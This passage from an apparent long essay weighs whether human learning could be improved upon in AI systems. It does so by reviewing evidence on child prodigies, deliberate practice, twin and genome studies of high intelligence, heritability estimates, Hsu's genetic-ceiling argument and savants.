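Even if Cannell is right about energy, that would put little limit on how capable a machine can be. A bicycle may convert a rider's effort into motion about as efficiently as possible, but a motorcycle is still faster. A data centre can use a million times as much power as a brain, and Cannell accepts that machines could exceed people by using more hardware and running faster.

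The altered mice suggest that the brain's learning algorithm could get more out of the same experience on some tasks, because they outperformed littermates that had the same training. This is compatible with Cannell's view if the mice became worse at enough other things. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to test them on a very wide range of tasks, preferably in a more natural environment.

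### Which costs would a machine share?

The limits on the size of a baby's head don't apply to a machine, which can be as large as a warehouse. An animal has to find food for its energy, but a machine's owner can pay for more electricity if better learning is worth it. Side effects such as pain arise because one molecule has several functions in the body, but an engineer can change how a program stores memories without changing anything else.

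Seizures are a slightly different case, because artificial networks can become unstable too. A brain whose neurons excite each other too strongly can lose control of its activity, as happened more readily in the rats exposed to valproic acid. In an artificial network whose learning rate is too high, each correction may overshoot by more than the last, until the network has lost everything useful it learned. But engineers can limit the size of each correction, and if training still fails, they can go back to a saved copy. Brains need a wider margin of safety because an animal can't be restored after a fatal seizure.

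Other drawbacks come from learning itself. Mice whose connections couldn't weaken properly had poor memories, and a program that never discards a coincidence will have a similar problem. An engineer can reduce the trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable by running a fast learner and a slow one together and using whichever has predicted better recently, but this takes about twice as much computing.

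No setting can supply information that experience doesn't contain. A program would need new information, such as a traffic report, to forecast the commuter's journey better than the true average does.

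## Are child prodigies a different kind of learner?

Mice with one altered gene can learn more than their littermates from the same training. Child prodigies look like a human equivalent because they reach an adult professional level while most children are still learning the basics. They may learn more from each hour of practice, but starting earlier or practising longer can also put a child far ahead, and a big lead at age eight may disappear by age 40.

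Suppose every pianist has a skill ceiling, and each year of practice closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

| Learner | Ceiling | Gap closed each year | Level after 4 years | Level after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 100 | 20% | 59 | 99 |
| Faster | 100 | 40% | 87 | 100 |
| Higher ceiling | 147 | 20% | 87 | 145 |

After four years, a child who learns faster than most and a child who can eventually become more skilled than most would both look like prodigies, and nobody could tell which was which. After 20 years, the faster learner's lead over a typical person would have almost gone. An artificial system modelled on the faster learner would need less training than one modelled on a typical person but would end up no better.

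### Testing prodigies

Ruthsatz and Urbach (2012), in *Child prodigy*, describe eight prodigies they found through television programmes, the internet and referrals. Four were musicians, one was a painter and one was a mathematician. The other two had switched from music, one to painting and one to experimental cooking. All eight were aged 7 to 32 when Ruthsatz tested them.

Seven of the prodigies took a full intelligence test. Their IQs ranged from 108, which about 30% of people exceed, to 147, and averaged 128. Their visual and spatial scores varied even more, from 71 to 152. The painter scored 88 on this part, below the population average, although her pictures sold for thousands of dollars.

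All eight prodigies did extremely well on working memory. In one task, they heard a series of sentences and had to repeat the last word of each. In another, they watched the examiner tap out a sequence and had to recall it in order. Their scores ranged from 138 to 152 and averaged 147, more than three standard deviations above the population mean.

Practice probably doesn't explain these scores. SF, the student who learned to repeat 79 digits, could still remember only about six letters, so years at the piano shouldn't much improve someone's memory for the last words of sentences. But a good working memory can't fully explain prodigies, because nearly 11 million people alive today should score more than 3 SD above the mean, and hardly any of them were prodigies.

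Working memory is also distinct from learning rate. A child who can hold a longer phrase of music in mind learns more from each hearing, even if the connections in their brain change at the usual speed.

The prodigies also filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits, with statements such as "I tend to notice details that others do not". They averaged 8.5 out of 10 for attention to detail, compared with 6.7 for a group of autistic adults and 5.3 for controls. Their total scores were much closer to those of the controls. Three of the eight prodigies had an autism diagnosis, but they scored slightly lower on attention to detail than the other five.

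The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of children who had practised as much without becoming famous. The controls for the questionnaire were 174 adults who had replied to a mailing. All eight prodigies had appeared on television, and a child who can play a piece back after one hearing makes better television than one who learns it slowly and plays it well. Choosing prodigies this way could favour those with exceptional memories.

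According to Hambrick's *What Makes a Prodigy?*, Ruthsatz and her colleagues later compared eight prodigies in music, five in mathematics and five in art. Their IQs ranged from 100 to 147, and their working memory scores averaged 140. The music prodigies tended to have higher IQs and better working memory and spatial ability than the art prodigies, which makes it less likely that all prodigies share one unusual kind of brain. But half of the 18 had already taken part in earlier studies, according to Scientific American's *The Mind of the Prodigy*, so the high working memory scores are only partly new.

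These studies don't directly measure how fast prodigies learn. The best evidence on speed is what families remember. One violinist's mother said he finished in a month or two what usually takes children two years. The painter took up painting at 13 and won a national award 18 months later. Ruthsatz and Urbach don't say how many hours either prodigy practised, so we can't work out how much each learned per hour.

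The two prodigies who switched fields are more interesting, because quick success in a second field suggests a general ability to learn. But one of them had made platinum-selling records before he exhibited his paintings, which may be partly why galleries were interested in him.

### Is there a genetic link with autism?

Ruthsatz began to suspect a link with autism after happening to meet a prodigy's severely autistic cousin. In the 2012 study, four of the eight families had at least one member with an autism diagnosis. If one in 120 people is autistic, the rate Ruthsatz and Urbach give, the chance that three or more of eight randomly chosen children would be autistic is about one in 30,000. But these children weren't randomly chosen, and journalists may be more likely to find an autistic prodigy because the story is more striking.

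In 2015 Ruthsatz, the geneticist Christopher Bartlett and colleagues looked for a genetic link between prodigy and autism. They took saliva from five prodigies and between four and 14 relatives of each, according to Ohio State University's *Autism and prodigy share a common genetic link* (2015). Every prodigy had at least one relative diagnosed with autism. The researchers sequenced the small part of the genome that codes for proteins and found a region of chromosome 1 that the prodigies shared with their autistic relatives. Disability Scoop's *Prodigies, People With Autism Share Genetic Link* (2015) adds that the prodigies' other relatives did not share it, but puts the number of families at 11.

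The study is tiny by either count. Close relatives share long stretches of DNA anyway, and the region contains many genes. Bartlett said the team had not found the genes or mutations responsible, and he told Pediatrics Nationwide (*Prodigy and Autism Share a Common Genetic Link, Study Finds*, 2015) that they still wanted to learn how big the effect was and whether it applied to other groups. Every family also included an autistic person, so the study can't show whether prodigies without autistic relatives carry anything unusual.

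No replication seems to have been published. National Geographic (2018) reported that Guy Rouleau, a geneticist at McGill University, was analysing the findings further and studying savants. He thought prodigies, savants and other autistic people might have similar genes with different effects, or each group might have its own genes. Until someone finds the same region in a new set of families, the result provides very little evidence about how prodigies learn.

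### How much does practice explain?

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) made the best-known case that exceptional skill comes from practice. In the paper, "deliberate practice" means activities designed specifically to improve performance, which excludes playing for fun. Ericsson and his colleagues asked violinists at a German music academy to estimate how much they had practised each year of their lives. By the age of 20, the best violinists had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800, and the least accomplished for about 4,600. The researchers concluded that a lifelong effort to improve could explain the difference between experts and other people, without appealing to rare innate talent.

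Very young prodigies are hard to explain by hours of practice. A child who starts at three and practises for three hours a day will have done about 4,400 hours by the age of seven, fewer than the least accomplished violinists had done. If that child really played as well as the best 20-year-olds, they would have reached that level in less than half the practice time. But audiences make allowances for a seven-year-old, so a fairer test would have judges listen to recordings without knowing which players were children.

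*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. Differences in practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games such as chess, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. A 2018 *Corrigendum* changed these figures slightly.

A figure of 21% corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. Of two musicians picked at random from these studies, the one who had practised more would be the better musician about 65% of the time. Practice therefore matters a good deal, but much less than it would if it were nearly the whole explanation.

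The percentages measure how much of the difference in skill between people is explained by practice, not how much of one person's skill comes from it. If every violinist had practised for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. The figure for professions is probably so low partly because almost everyone in a profession has had years of training. That figure also rests on only seven results from 321 people.

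People's estimates of their own practice are unreliable too. Random errors in these estimates would hide part of the effect of practice, but good players may assume that they must have practised a lot, which would exaggerate it. Practice explained 20% of the variation in studies that interviewed people about their past but only 5% in those that used a log kept at the time.

Ericsson and Harwell replied in 2019 that the meta-analysis had defined deliberate practice too broadly. The term originally meant practising alone towards goals that a teacher had set for that student, and they argued that such practice explains considerably more than the meta-analysis had found. The objection is reasonable, because two hours of playing through familiar pieces may teach a pianist almost nothing. But Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019) reports that in a repeat of the violinist study,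 practice explained 26% of the differences between violinists, compared with 48% in the original.

Chess gives a better idea of how much people differ in learning speed. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli in which some players of master level had practised for just over 3,000 hours and others for more than 23,000. Some of this difference must come from better coaching, an earlier start or badly remembered hours. But even if these explained half of the almost eightfold difference on a logarithmic scale, the fastest learners would still get nearly three times as much out of each hour as the slowest.

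### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that geniuses are made and set out to prove it with his own children. He and his wife taught their three daughters at home and gave them intensive chess training from early childhood. Susan became a grandmaster and women's world champion. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, the youngest ever at the time, and later reached eighth in the world rankings. Sofia became an international master, one level below grandmaster.

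This is much better evidence for training than the usual story of a successful child with devoted parents, because Polgár committed himself to the idea before anyone could know whether his daughters had talent. Two of his three daughters became grandmasters. If only one child in 1,000 could become a grandmaster, a family with three children would have about one chance in 330 of including even one.

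However, the sisters had the same parents, so any inherited ability in one of them was more likely to occur in the others. Raising adopted children in the same way would have been a more informative experiment, but Polgár didn't do that. Other parents have surely tried something similar with less success, and hardly anyone has heard of them. The sisters also reached quite different levels despite a very similar upbringing. Polgár showed that a family can create prodigies on purpose, but we can't tell how many families could do it.

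### Twins who practise different amounts

Comparing identical twins can help separate the effects of practice from those of inherited ability. If practice improves musical ability, the twin who practises more should be better. If instead the same genes make people both musical and keen to practise, people who practise more will still be better on average across the population, but the twin who practises more should be no better than the other.

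Miriam Mosing and colleagues tested whether practice improves musical discrimination in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins. Across the whole group, people who had practised music more were somewhat better at it. But within pairs of identical twins, the twin who had practised more was no better.

The test asked people to judge whether melodies, rhythms or notes differed, not to play an instrument. A twin who has had ten years of violin lessons will still play the violin better than one who has never played. The study therefore doesn't refute Ericsson and colleagues, who were writing about performance. It suggests that a good ear leads people to practise, rather than resulting from practice.

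It may also have missed a small effect. Identical twins often have similar musical histories, so much of the apparent difference between them could come from one twin misremembering. Few participants had probably practised as much as a professional. Practice in early childhood, when absolute pitch develops, might also matter more than the same number of hours later.

The twins' practice habits also provide evidence about motivation. Identical twins were more alike in how much they practised than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. From this, Mosing and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for 40% to 70% of the variation in practice. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) argue for a broader theory of expertise in which genes and surroundings influence practice as well as ability.

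This makes it harder to separate the motivation explanation from the others. Suppose a girl inherits a good ear, finds that the piano sounds wonderful, and plays for four hours a day because she can't bear to stop. If a study counts her hours, her skill will look like the result of practice. Ruthsatz and Urbach say that in every case the child, not the parents, had pushed the talent forward. Most of these accounts came from the parents, who may prefer not to see themselves as pushy. But if they are right, a prodigy's ability is partly the cause of the thousands of hours of practice that are supposed to explain it. The drive to practise could also be inherited separately from the ability, in which case a child with an ordinary ear might practise just as much but improve more slowly.

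### Do prodigies become the best adults?

If prodigies have a higher ceiling, they should be very common among the best adults. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. They concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. In sport, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of international adult athletes had not done so as juniors. Nearly 90% of all these athletes competed internationally only as juniors or only as adults, and the figure for chess is about the same.

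These percentages are weaker evidence against prodigies than they sound. For chess, Güllich and colleagues followed 77 children who had been in the under-14 world top ten, and traced the childhoods of 26 adults who had been in the senior top ten. If two groups of these sizes had ten people in common, 89% of the players would count as "different people", yet 38% of the adult stars would have been child stars. Given how many children play chess, it would be remarkable for a list of only 77 to include that many future adult stars.

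The most extreme figure is even less informative. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. The second group is five times as large as the first, so the figure would be 80% even if every one of those children became a top earner.

According to the review, early success is a very good sign of later success. The odds of reaching international senior championships are about 49 times as high for athletes who reached international junior championships as for other athletes. Most senior internationals still never reached the junior championships, because more than 99% of all athletes don't.

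Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had tended to be worse than their rivals when they were young. Future Nobel laureates had less impact early in their careers than people who were nominated but never won. World-class athletes had progressed more slowly than national-class ones and had spent more time on other sports. Chess players who reached the world top three had been 62 rating points weaker at 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth, so they would have been expected to score about 41% against that group. The chess comparison involved only 24 players.

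One possible reason is that children who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them. Güllich and colleagues also suggest that varied experience makes people better at learning, and that children who specialise early are more likely to burn out or get injured. If varied experience does improve learning, a prodigy who practises only the violin could be giving up later progress for an early lead.

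But the same pattern can appear even if early success is a huge advantage, as these invented numbers show:

| Children | Become national-class adults | Become world-class adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 early stars | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 others | 50 | 10 |

Suppose an early star is 100 times as likely as another child to become world-class, but only half of world-class adults were early stars, compared with two-thirds of national-class adults. Someone who studied only the adults would think early success was a bad sign. Real numbers could easily look like this, because a late starter has to improve very quickly to reach even the national level, and someone improving that quickly may well keep going.

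Critics made this point soon after the review appeared. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who argued that early and adult performance can be positively related in the whole population but negatively related among the elite because of who counts as elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations and data from chess and athletics in which the size and even the direction of such relationships depended on who remained in the sample and how narrowly researchers defined the elite. A similar problem may affect studies of practice. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, found that practice explained only about 1% of the differences among elite athletes, who have all practised a great deal.

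Güllich and colleagues considered whether their results could be a statistical artefact. They argued that neither a narrow range of ability nor the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones would produce a negative relationship. They may be right about those two artefacts, but selection can also produce a negative relationship. Their data show that many of the best adults developed late, but not that a prodigy would have done better by starting slowly.

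The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoids this problem by starting with children and following them for decades. Since the early 1970s, its researchers have identified 12- and 13-year-olds who did exceptionally well on the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for much older students. One group of 320 had scores that about one child in 10,000 reaches. By age 38, 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than those who had only just qualified.

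So there was no sign in this group that being further ahead as a child stopped mattering. But a doctorate is much easier to earn than a Nobel Prize, and the study offered many of the children faster courses, which may have helped them. Most of the children also weren't prodigies in the strict sense. A 12-year-old who reasons like a good 18-year-old is very advanced but can't yet do the work of a professional mathematician.

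### A higher ceiling or an earlier arrival?

There is much better evidence that prodigies reach a high level early than that they can eventually reach a higher level than other people. Many start very young and practise a lot, and their working memory probably helps them learn more from each hour of practice. None of this requires a new kind of learning algorithm. An unusually good working memory, a strong interest and a supportive family could be enough. A child needs all three at once, which would help explain why prodigies are so much rarer than people with excellent memories. This doesn't settle whether the inherited part is just the far end of ordinary variation.

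Some prodigies become the best in their field, such as the mathematician Terence Tao and the chess champion Gukesh Dommaraju. Other people reach the same level after seeming less remarkable when young, and Güllich and colleagues give Charles Darwin and Ludwig van Beethoven as examples. If prodigies generally had a much higher ceiling, late developers should rarely match them.

Some prodigies leave their field, so we can't conclude that most reach a ceiling. Someone who plays music professionally at ten and then becomes a doctor won't be among the world's leading musicians at 40, but nobody knows how good they would have been if they had carried on.

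## Are the most able people just the far end of ordinary genetic variation?

The prodigies Ruthsatz tested had working memories about three standard deviations above average. This could be the far end of the same variation that makes one ordinary person slightly better than another at remembering a phone number. Or prodigies could have something in their brains that other people lack, though it is very unlikely to be complex new machinery.

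### Why nobody should have new mental machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, imagines an adaptation that works only in people who have six particular genes, each carried by one person in ten. If the genes are independent, one person in a million has all six. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the same general argument earlier, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*.

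One in a million would still be 8,000 people today, so the argument doesn't show that such a person could never exist. But it is hard to see how the machinery could have evolved. Natural selection favours a gene that helps its carriers on average, and each of these genes helps only the one carrier in 100,000 who also has the other five. Even if someone had one copy of all six, each of their children would have only a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting the full set from them.

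Complex biological machinery has to evolve gradually. One gene spreads through almost the whole species, which makes a second gene useful, and so on. By the time the machinery is sophisticated, everyone has it. Yudkowsky compares this to birds, where one may have slightly smoother feathers than another but both have wings. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common genetic improvements that happened to work well together, but he can't have had a new kind of brain.

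As a reader pointed out, a gene that depends on one other gene may not need the other to be nearly universal. If one person in five has the first gene, the second gets a fifth of its full benefit, which may be enough for it to spread. But a gene that depends on five others, each carried by one person in five, gets less than a three-thousandth of its full benefit.

Selection can also maintain two types within a species if each does better when it is rare. Yudkowsky accepts this for the two sexes. In such cases a simple genetic switch can determine which of two complex designs develops, because everyone carries most of the instructions for both. There is no evidence that savants or prodigies are such a type.

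This argument is compatible with small genetic changes having large effects. A single mutation can adjust machinery that everyone has, as it did in some of the altered mice, and so can an injury. It is also hard to judge how much new machinery a feat would require. Drawing a skyline from memory seems to require some, but it may only seem that way because most people draw so little.

### How many extreme people should there be?

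If an ability follows a bell curve, as the genetic-tail explanation implies, the number of people falls faster and faster towards the top:

| SDs above the mean | One person in | People among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | 10.8 million |
| 4 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 780 billion | 0.01 |

The best person alive at something should therefore be a little more than 6 SD above average. Someone at 8 SD would be strong evidence that the curve doesn't apply to them.

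The table applies to one ability, chosen in advance. But researchers heard about remarkable people, such as calendar calculators, and then studied whatever they were remarkable at. This makes a one-in-a-billion skill much less surprising. If there are 1,000 abilities that could make someone famous, there should be about 8,000 cases of a person more than 6 SD above the mean in one of them.

### Why IQ scores can't settle it

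It is hard to check the prediction by counting people with very high IQs, because IQ scores are based on rank. Test publishers find where a person's raw score falls among other people's and convert that position to a scale with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. The scores form a bell curve because the publishers designed the scale that way.

Readers discussed this problem in the comments on an online essay, *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025), where an OOM is a factor of ten. One pointed out that ability might be the product of several factors, such as brain size and the number of connections per neuron, rather than their sum. A few people would then be vastly more able than everyone else. IQ scores would look the same in either case, because they rank people without showing how far apart they are.

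Tests also have too few hard questions to tell the highest scorers apart. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 exceptionally high scorers with 3,253 ordinary people. The ordinary group took a test that couldn't give a score much above 150. The high scorers had taken American university entrance exams at age 12, and a conversion formula put their IQs between 144 and 214, with 94% above 170.

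Those estimates can't be ordinary IQ scores. On a bell curve, only about one person in 650,000 is above 170, so finding 1,300 would require searching through more than 850 million children. Spain and colleagues also describe the group as the top 0.03% of the population, which corresponds to an IQ above about 151. *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence* gives a cutoff of 147 for almost the same group. The conversion formula may account for all of the apparent excess of geniuses over the bell curve when the figure of 170 is taken at face value.

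### Do the same genes explain high ability?

Relatives provide better evidence than counting. *Thinking positively*, by Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), explains how, using intellectual disability as an example. Siblings of people with mild disability have an average IQ of about 85, which suggests that the family shares many genetic variants that lower IQ. The average is nearly 100 for siblings of people with severe disability, which often comes from a new mutation that the rest of the family lacks.

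If genius came from a rare accident, the siblings of very able people should be ordinary. Shakeshaft and colleagues tested this with the records of three million Swedish men who took the same kind of intelligence test at 18 for conscription. They studied the top 5%, who had IQs above about 125 and averaged 1.98 standard deviations above the mean.

| Relative of a man in the top 5% | Pairs | Relative's average score |
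|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 185 | 1.39 SD above the mean |
| Fraternal twin | 196 | 0.95 SD |
| Other brother | 28,339 | 0.81 SD |

The brothers were well above average, so most high scorers weren't isolated accidents. Fraternal twins share only half of the genes that vary, so doubling the difference between identical and fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the top group and everyone else is due to genes. This estimate is 44%, and a more careful calculation gives 40%.

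This also counts against an older idea called emergenesis, which holds that genius depends on a rare combination of interacting genes. Only an identical twin is likely to share the whole combination, so identical twins should be more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. They weren't in either the top group or the full sample. However, people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, which makes fraternal twins more alike and could hide some of the effect.

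Shakeshaft and colleagues concluded that high intelligence is the upper end of ordinary variation, though their results leave open the possibility that the top group differs somewhat from everyone else. Genes explained 40% of the top group's advantage (95% confidence interval 28% to 52%), but 58% of the variation in the whole sample (53% to 63%). The two percentages measure slightly different things, and the test recorded only nine levels of ability, so the gap may not mean much.

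A bigger limitation is that men in the top 5% are not very exceptional. Twin studies can't look at much higher levels of ability, because twins and extremely able people are both rare. Shakeshaft and colleagues calculated that it would take a population of 80 million to find 200 pairs of twins in the top 0.025%.

DNA studies can address this question without twins. *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (Zabaneh et al., 2018) compared 1,238 people from the top 0.03% of intelligence with 8,172 people from the general population. The genetic correlation between being in the top group and ordinary differences in IQ was 0.86. A correlation of 1 would mean that common variants had the same relative effects on both, and 0 would mean that their effects on the two were unrelated. Even two studies of ordinary IQ might fall short of 1 if they used different tests.

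A score based on the variants that distinguished the top group also predicted differences among 3,414 ordinary people, although it explained only 1.6% of them. Three variants in one gene were significantly more or less common in the top group, but this result didn't appear in studies of ordinary IQ. So the genetics of being the most able person in 3,000 seems to be mostly the same as that of being slightly above average, but we can't tell from these results whether this is also true of the most able person in a billion.

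### Rare harmful variants

Zabaneh and colleagues mainly studied common variants, and rare ones could still make the extremes genetically different from the rest of the population. Natural selection tends to keep seriously harmful variants rare, so rare variants can have much larger effects than common ones.

Spain and colleagues looked for rare variants that change proteins and found none that reliably raised intelligence. Among the 467 rare variants whose frequencies differed most between the high scorers and the comparison group, those more common in the high scorers outnumbered the others by 3.4 to 1. Because the groups differed in size, the ratio expected by chance was 6.4 to 1. The high scorers therefore seem to have had fewer rare variants than expected, as they would if such variants usually do harm. Differences in ancestry between the groups could also have produced the result.

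On this evidence, a very able person probably has many common genetic variants that each help slightly and few of the rare harmful ones, rather than a rare gene for genius.

In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the strongest case against treating extremes as the far end of ordinary genetic variation. They used UK Biobank data on 74 traits, mostly blood and body measurements, with some cognitive and behavioural traits. For each trait they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many common variants. If common variants explained the extremes as well as they explain the middle, the score should keep rising steadily with the trait, up to its highest values.

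For 68 of the traits, the genetic scores of people in the top 1%, the bottom 1% or both departed from what the rest of the curve predicted. The scores were usually closer to average than predicted, so something the score doesn't measure must have put many of these people at the extremes. The gap was larger in the most extreme 0.1%. Adding known rare variants to the score reduced the gap in most of the cases where Souaiaia and colleagues could test this, and closed about half of it on average in the 11 clearest cases.

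This weakens any inference from the top 5% to the top one in a million. But the two ends of a trait can differ. For traits where people with higher values had more children, the gap was about four times as large at the bottom as at the top. If high intelligence helped people leave descendants for most of human history, rare variants should matter mainly at the low end, which would fit what Spain and colleagues found. However, the number of children people have today is a poor guide to whether it did.

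The University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* (2026) reports that rare variants are most strongly linked to cognitive ability in early childhood, while common variants matter more later. Martin (2026), in *Genetics of neurodevelopmental disorders and cognition*, adds that the effects vary across the range of ability. The genes that help put some children furthest ahead at five may therefore differ somewhat from those that contribute to the highest ability in adults.

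### How heritable is intelligence?

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait across a population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers agree that the heritability of intelligence is well above zero but disagree about how high it is. Twin studies suggest about 60%, according to *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Early studies of DNA could account for only a small part of that.

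*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used complete genomes from up to 347,630 people in UK Biobank. It estimated the heritability of scores on a short reasoning test at 33% from the genomes of unrelated people and 41% from comparisons between relatives, a difference that could be due to chance. Without a correction for where people lived, the genetic estimate was too high, because families with similar genes tend to live in the same places.

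Another post on the blog, *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* (2025), says that both sides of the argument welcomed the study but disagreed about which of them had won. One interpretation is that geneticists have now found most of the heritability they were looking for, since 33% isn't far from 41%. But both figures are well below 60%, so one could also conclude that twin studies must have overestimated heritability.

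The geneticist Sasha Gusev takes the second view in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. He points out that three newer methods all give an average heritability of about 30% across a range of traits. One of them compares pairs of siblings who share more of their DNA with pairs who share less. This avoids much of the confusion between genes and upbringing, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. But the estimates for any one trait are often very uncertain.

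Defenders of the higher figure can reply that UK Biobank's reasoning test takes only two minutes. If 30% of the variation in scores is measurement error, a heritability of 33% for the scores means 47% for the ability itself. Many participants also never took the test, and Martin's group found that statistically estimating their missing scores made the genetic results less biased.

If heritability is 58%, someone 6 SD above the mean in ability should have genes about 4.6 genetic SDs above average, where one genetic SD is the spread that genetic differences alone would produce. If heritability is 33%, the figure is about 3.4. The rest of their advantage comes from a good environment and luck. So even the most able person in the world probably doesn't have the best genes for ability, and many people with better genes never stand out.

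### How far could ordinary variants go?

It is possible to calculate how good the best combination of existing variants would be, if their effects simply add up. Suppose *N* variants affect ability, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common, and every helpful copy adds the same amount. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so a genome is like 2*N* coin tosses. The average person has *N* helpful copies, and the SD is √(*N*/2). The best possible genome has all 2*N*, which is *N* more than average, so it is

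*N* ÷ √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

genetic SDs above the mean. If *N* is 10,000, that is 141 SDs. Such a person would never be born by chance, since the odds against it are a number with about 6,000 digits.

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that about 10,000 genetic variants affect cognitive ability, and used a simple calculation to put the ceiling at around 100 standard deviations (SD) above average. If John von Neumann was 6 SD above average, he needed only about 600 more helpful variants than a typical person, which leaves thousands he didn't have. Hsu thinks some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person.

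Hsu's best evidence comes from farming. Over more than 100 generations, researchers bred one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low. The strains now differ in oil content by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection was still producing change. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken has ever come close to.

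The figure of 10,000 is shaky, as Hsu acknowledges. It came from counting how many more genetic differences there are between people whose abilities are further apart. The count rose by about 40 differences per SD, but the random noise was 50 to 100, so the method could show only that the figure wasn't much larger than 10,000.

The ceiling also depends heavily on how common the harmful versions are. Hsu's data suggested that most of the relevant variants were harmful and fairly rare. If a fraction *p* of all copies are harmful, the best possible genome is √(2*Np*/(1 − *p*)) SDs above the mean.

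| Share of copies that are harmful | Ceiling for 10,000 variants |
|---|---|
| 50% | 141 SDs |
| 20% | 71 SDs |
| 10% | 47 SDs |
| 1% | 14 SDs |

The ceiling is lower when harmful versions are rare, because the average person already has most of the good ones. It is also lower if some variants matter much more than others.

Even 14 SDs is far beyond anyone who has ever lived, but all these figures assume that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Hsu explains that they seem to add up among real people partly because combinations of rare variants are uncommon. If two rare variants each occur in one person in ten, only one person in 100 has both, so any special effect of the combination hardly shows in the population. Sexual reproduction also keeps breaking up combinations, much as in Yudkowsky's argument, so selection works mainly on variants that help on their own. Hsu stresses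 that the underlying biology can still involve many interactions. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* (2026) makes the related point that polygenic scores can't capture the effects of such interactions.

So additivity within the human range is weak evidence about what happens outside it. If 10% of copies are harmful, the average person has 2,000 harmful copies, and nearly everyone who has ever lived would have between 1,750 and 2,250. If the damage grows with the square of that number, the curve is almost straight over this narrow range, and geneticists would have trouble seeing the bend. But removing the last 100 copies would help only about a fortieth as much as removing the first 100, and removing all 2,000 would help only half as much as the straight line predicts.

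Height shows that the sum can give impossible results. Hsu's method gave roughly 10,000 variants for height too. If one genetic SD of height is 6 cm, someone 141 SDs above average would be more than 10 metres tall, and human bones couldn't support the weight. The brain must have similar limits, such as the risk of seizures, though nobody knows where they lie. Hsu's claim about von Neumann is more modest because it requires only about 12 SDs. The maize experiment makes that easier to believe, but a plant can store more oil without changing much else about how it works.

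### Where savants don't fit

Most of this evidence concerns general intelligence, and savants don't fit it well. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so someone 5 SD above average at music should also be above average in general intelligence. But many savants have an intellectual disability.

The size of the mismatch depends on how strongly the skill correlates with general ability. If there were no correlation, about 50 people alive today should be more than 5 SD above the mean in a given skill and also have an IQ below 70. With a correlation of 0.2 there should be about two, and with a correlation of 0.5 the chance of even one such person existing would be 1 in 7,000. There are several savant skills, which raises these numbers a little, and nobody knows how many SDs above the mean a savant like NP is. Practice could also raise someone's skill well above the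 level expected from their genes. Still, chance combinations of ordinary variants don't look like a good explanation for savants.

The far end of ordinary genetic variation also doesn't explain why savants are so often autistic. It can't explain skills that appear after a brain injury either, because the injury doesn't change a person's genes.

A small group with unusual brains could explain both the numbers and the link with autism. Suppose that 1% of people have the same learning mechanisms and average skill as everyone else, but their skill varies one and a half times as much because the settings of those mechanisms vary more. That group would include about 2,500 people more than 6 SD above the general average, compared with eight among the other 99%. Almost everyone at the extreme would come from the unusual group, even though most of its members would have no special skill.

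A study of savants' brothers and sisters could help decide between these possibilities. If savant skills were the far end of ordinary variation, and siblings were as alike in them as the Swedish brothers were in intelligence, the siblings of savants at 5 SD should average about 2 SD above the mean. If the skills came from injuries or new mutations, the siblings should be about average. Testing 20 siblings would be enough to tell, provided they hadn't spent their childhoods practising the same skill.

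## Does the spread among people show that a brain-like algorithm would be easy to improve?

Genetic differences can make one person far more able than another, even though both have the same kind of brain. Some writers on AI think such large differences between nearly identical brains suggest that a brain-like learning algorithm would be easy to improve.

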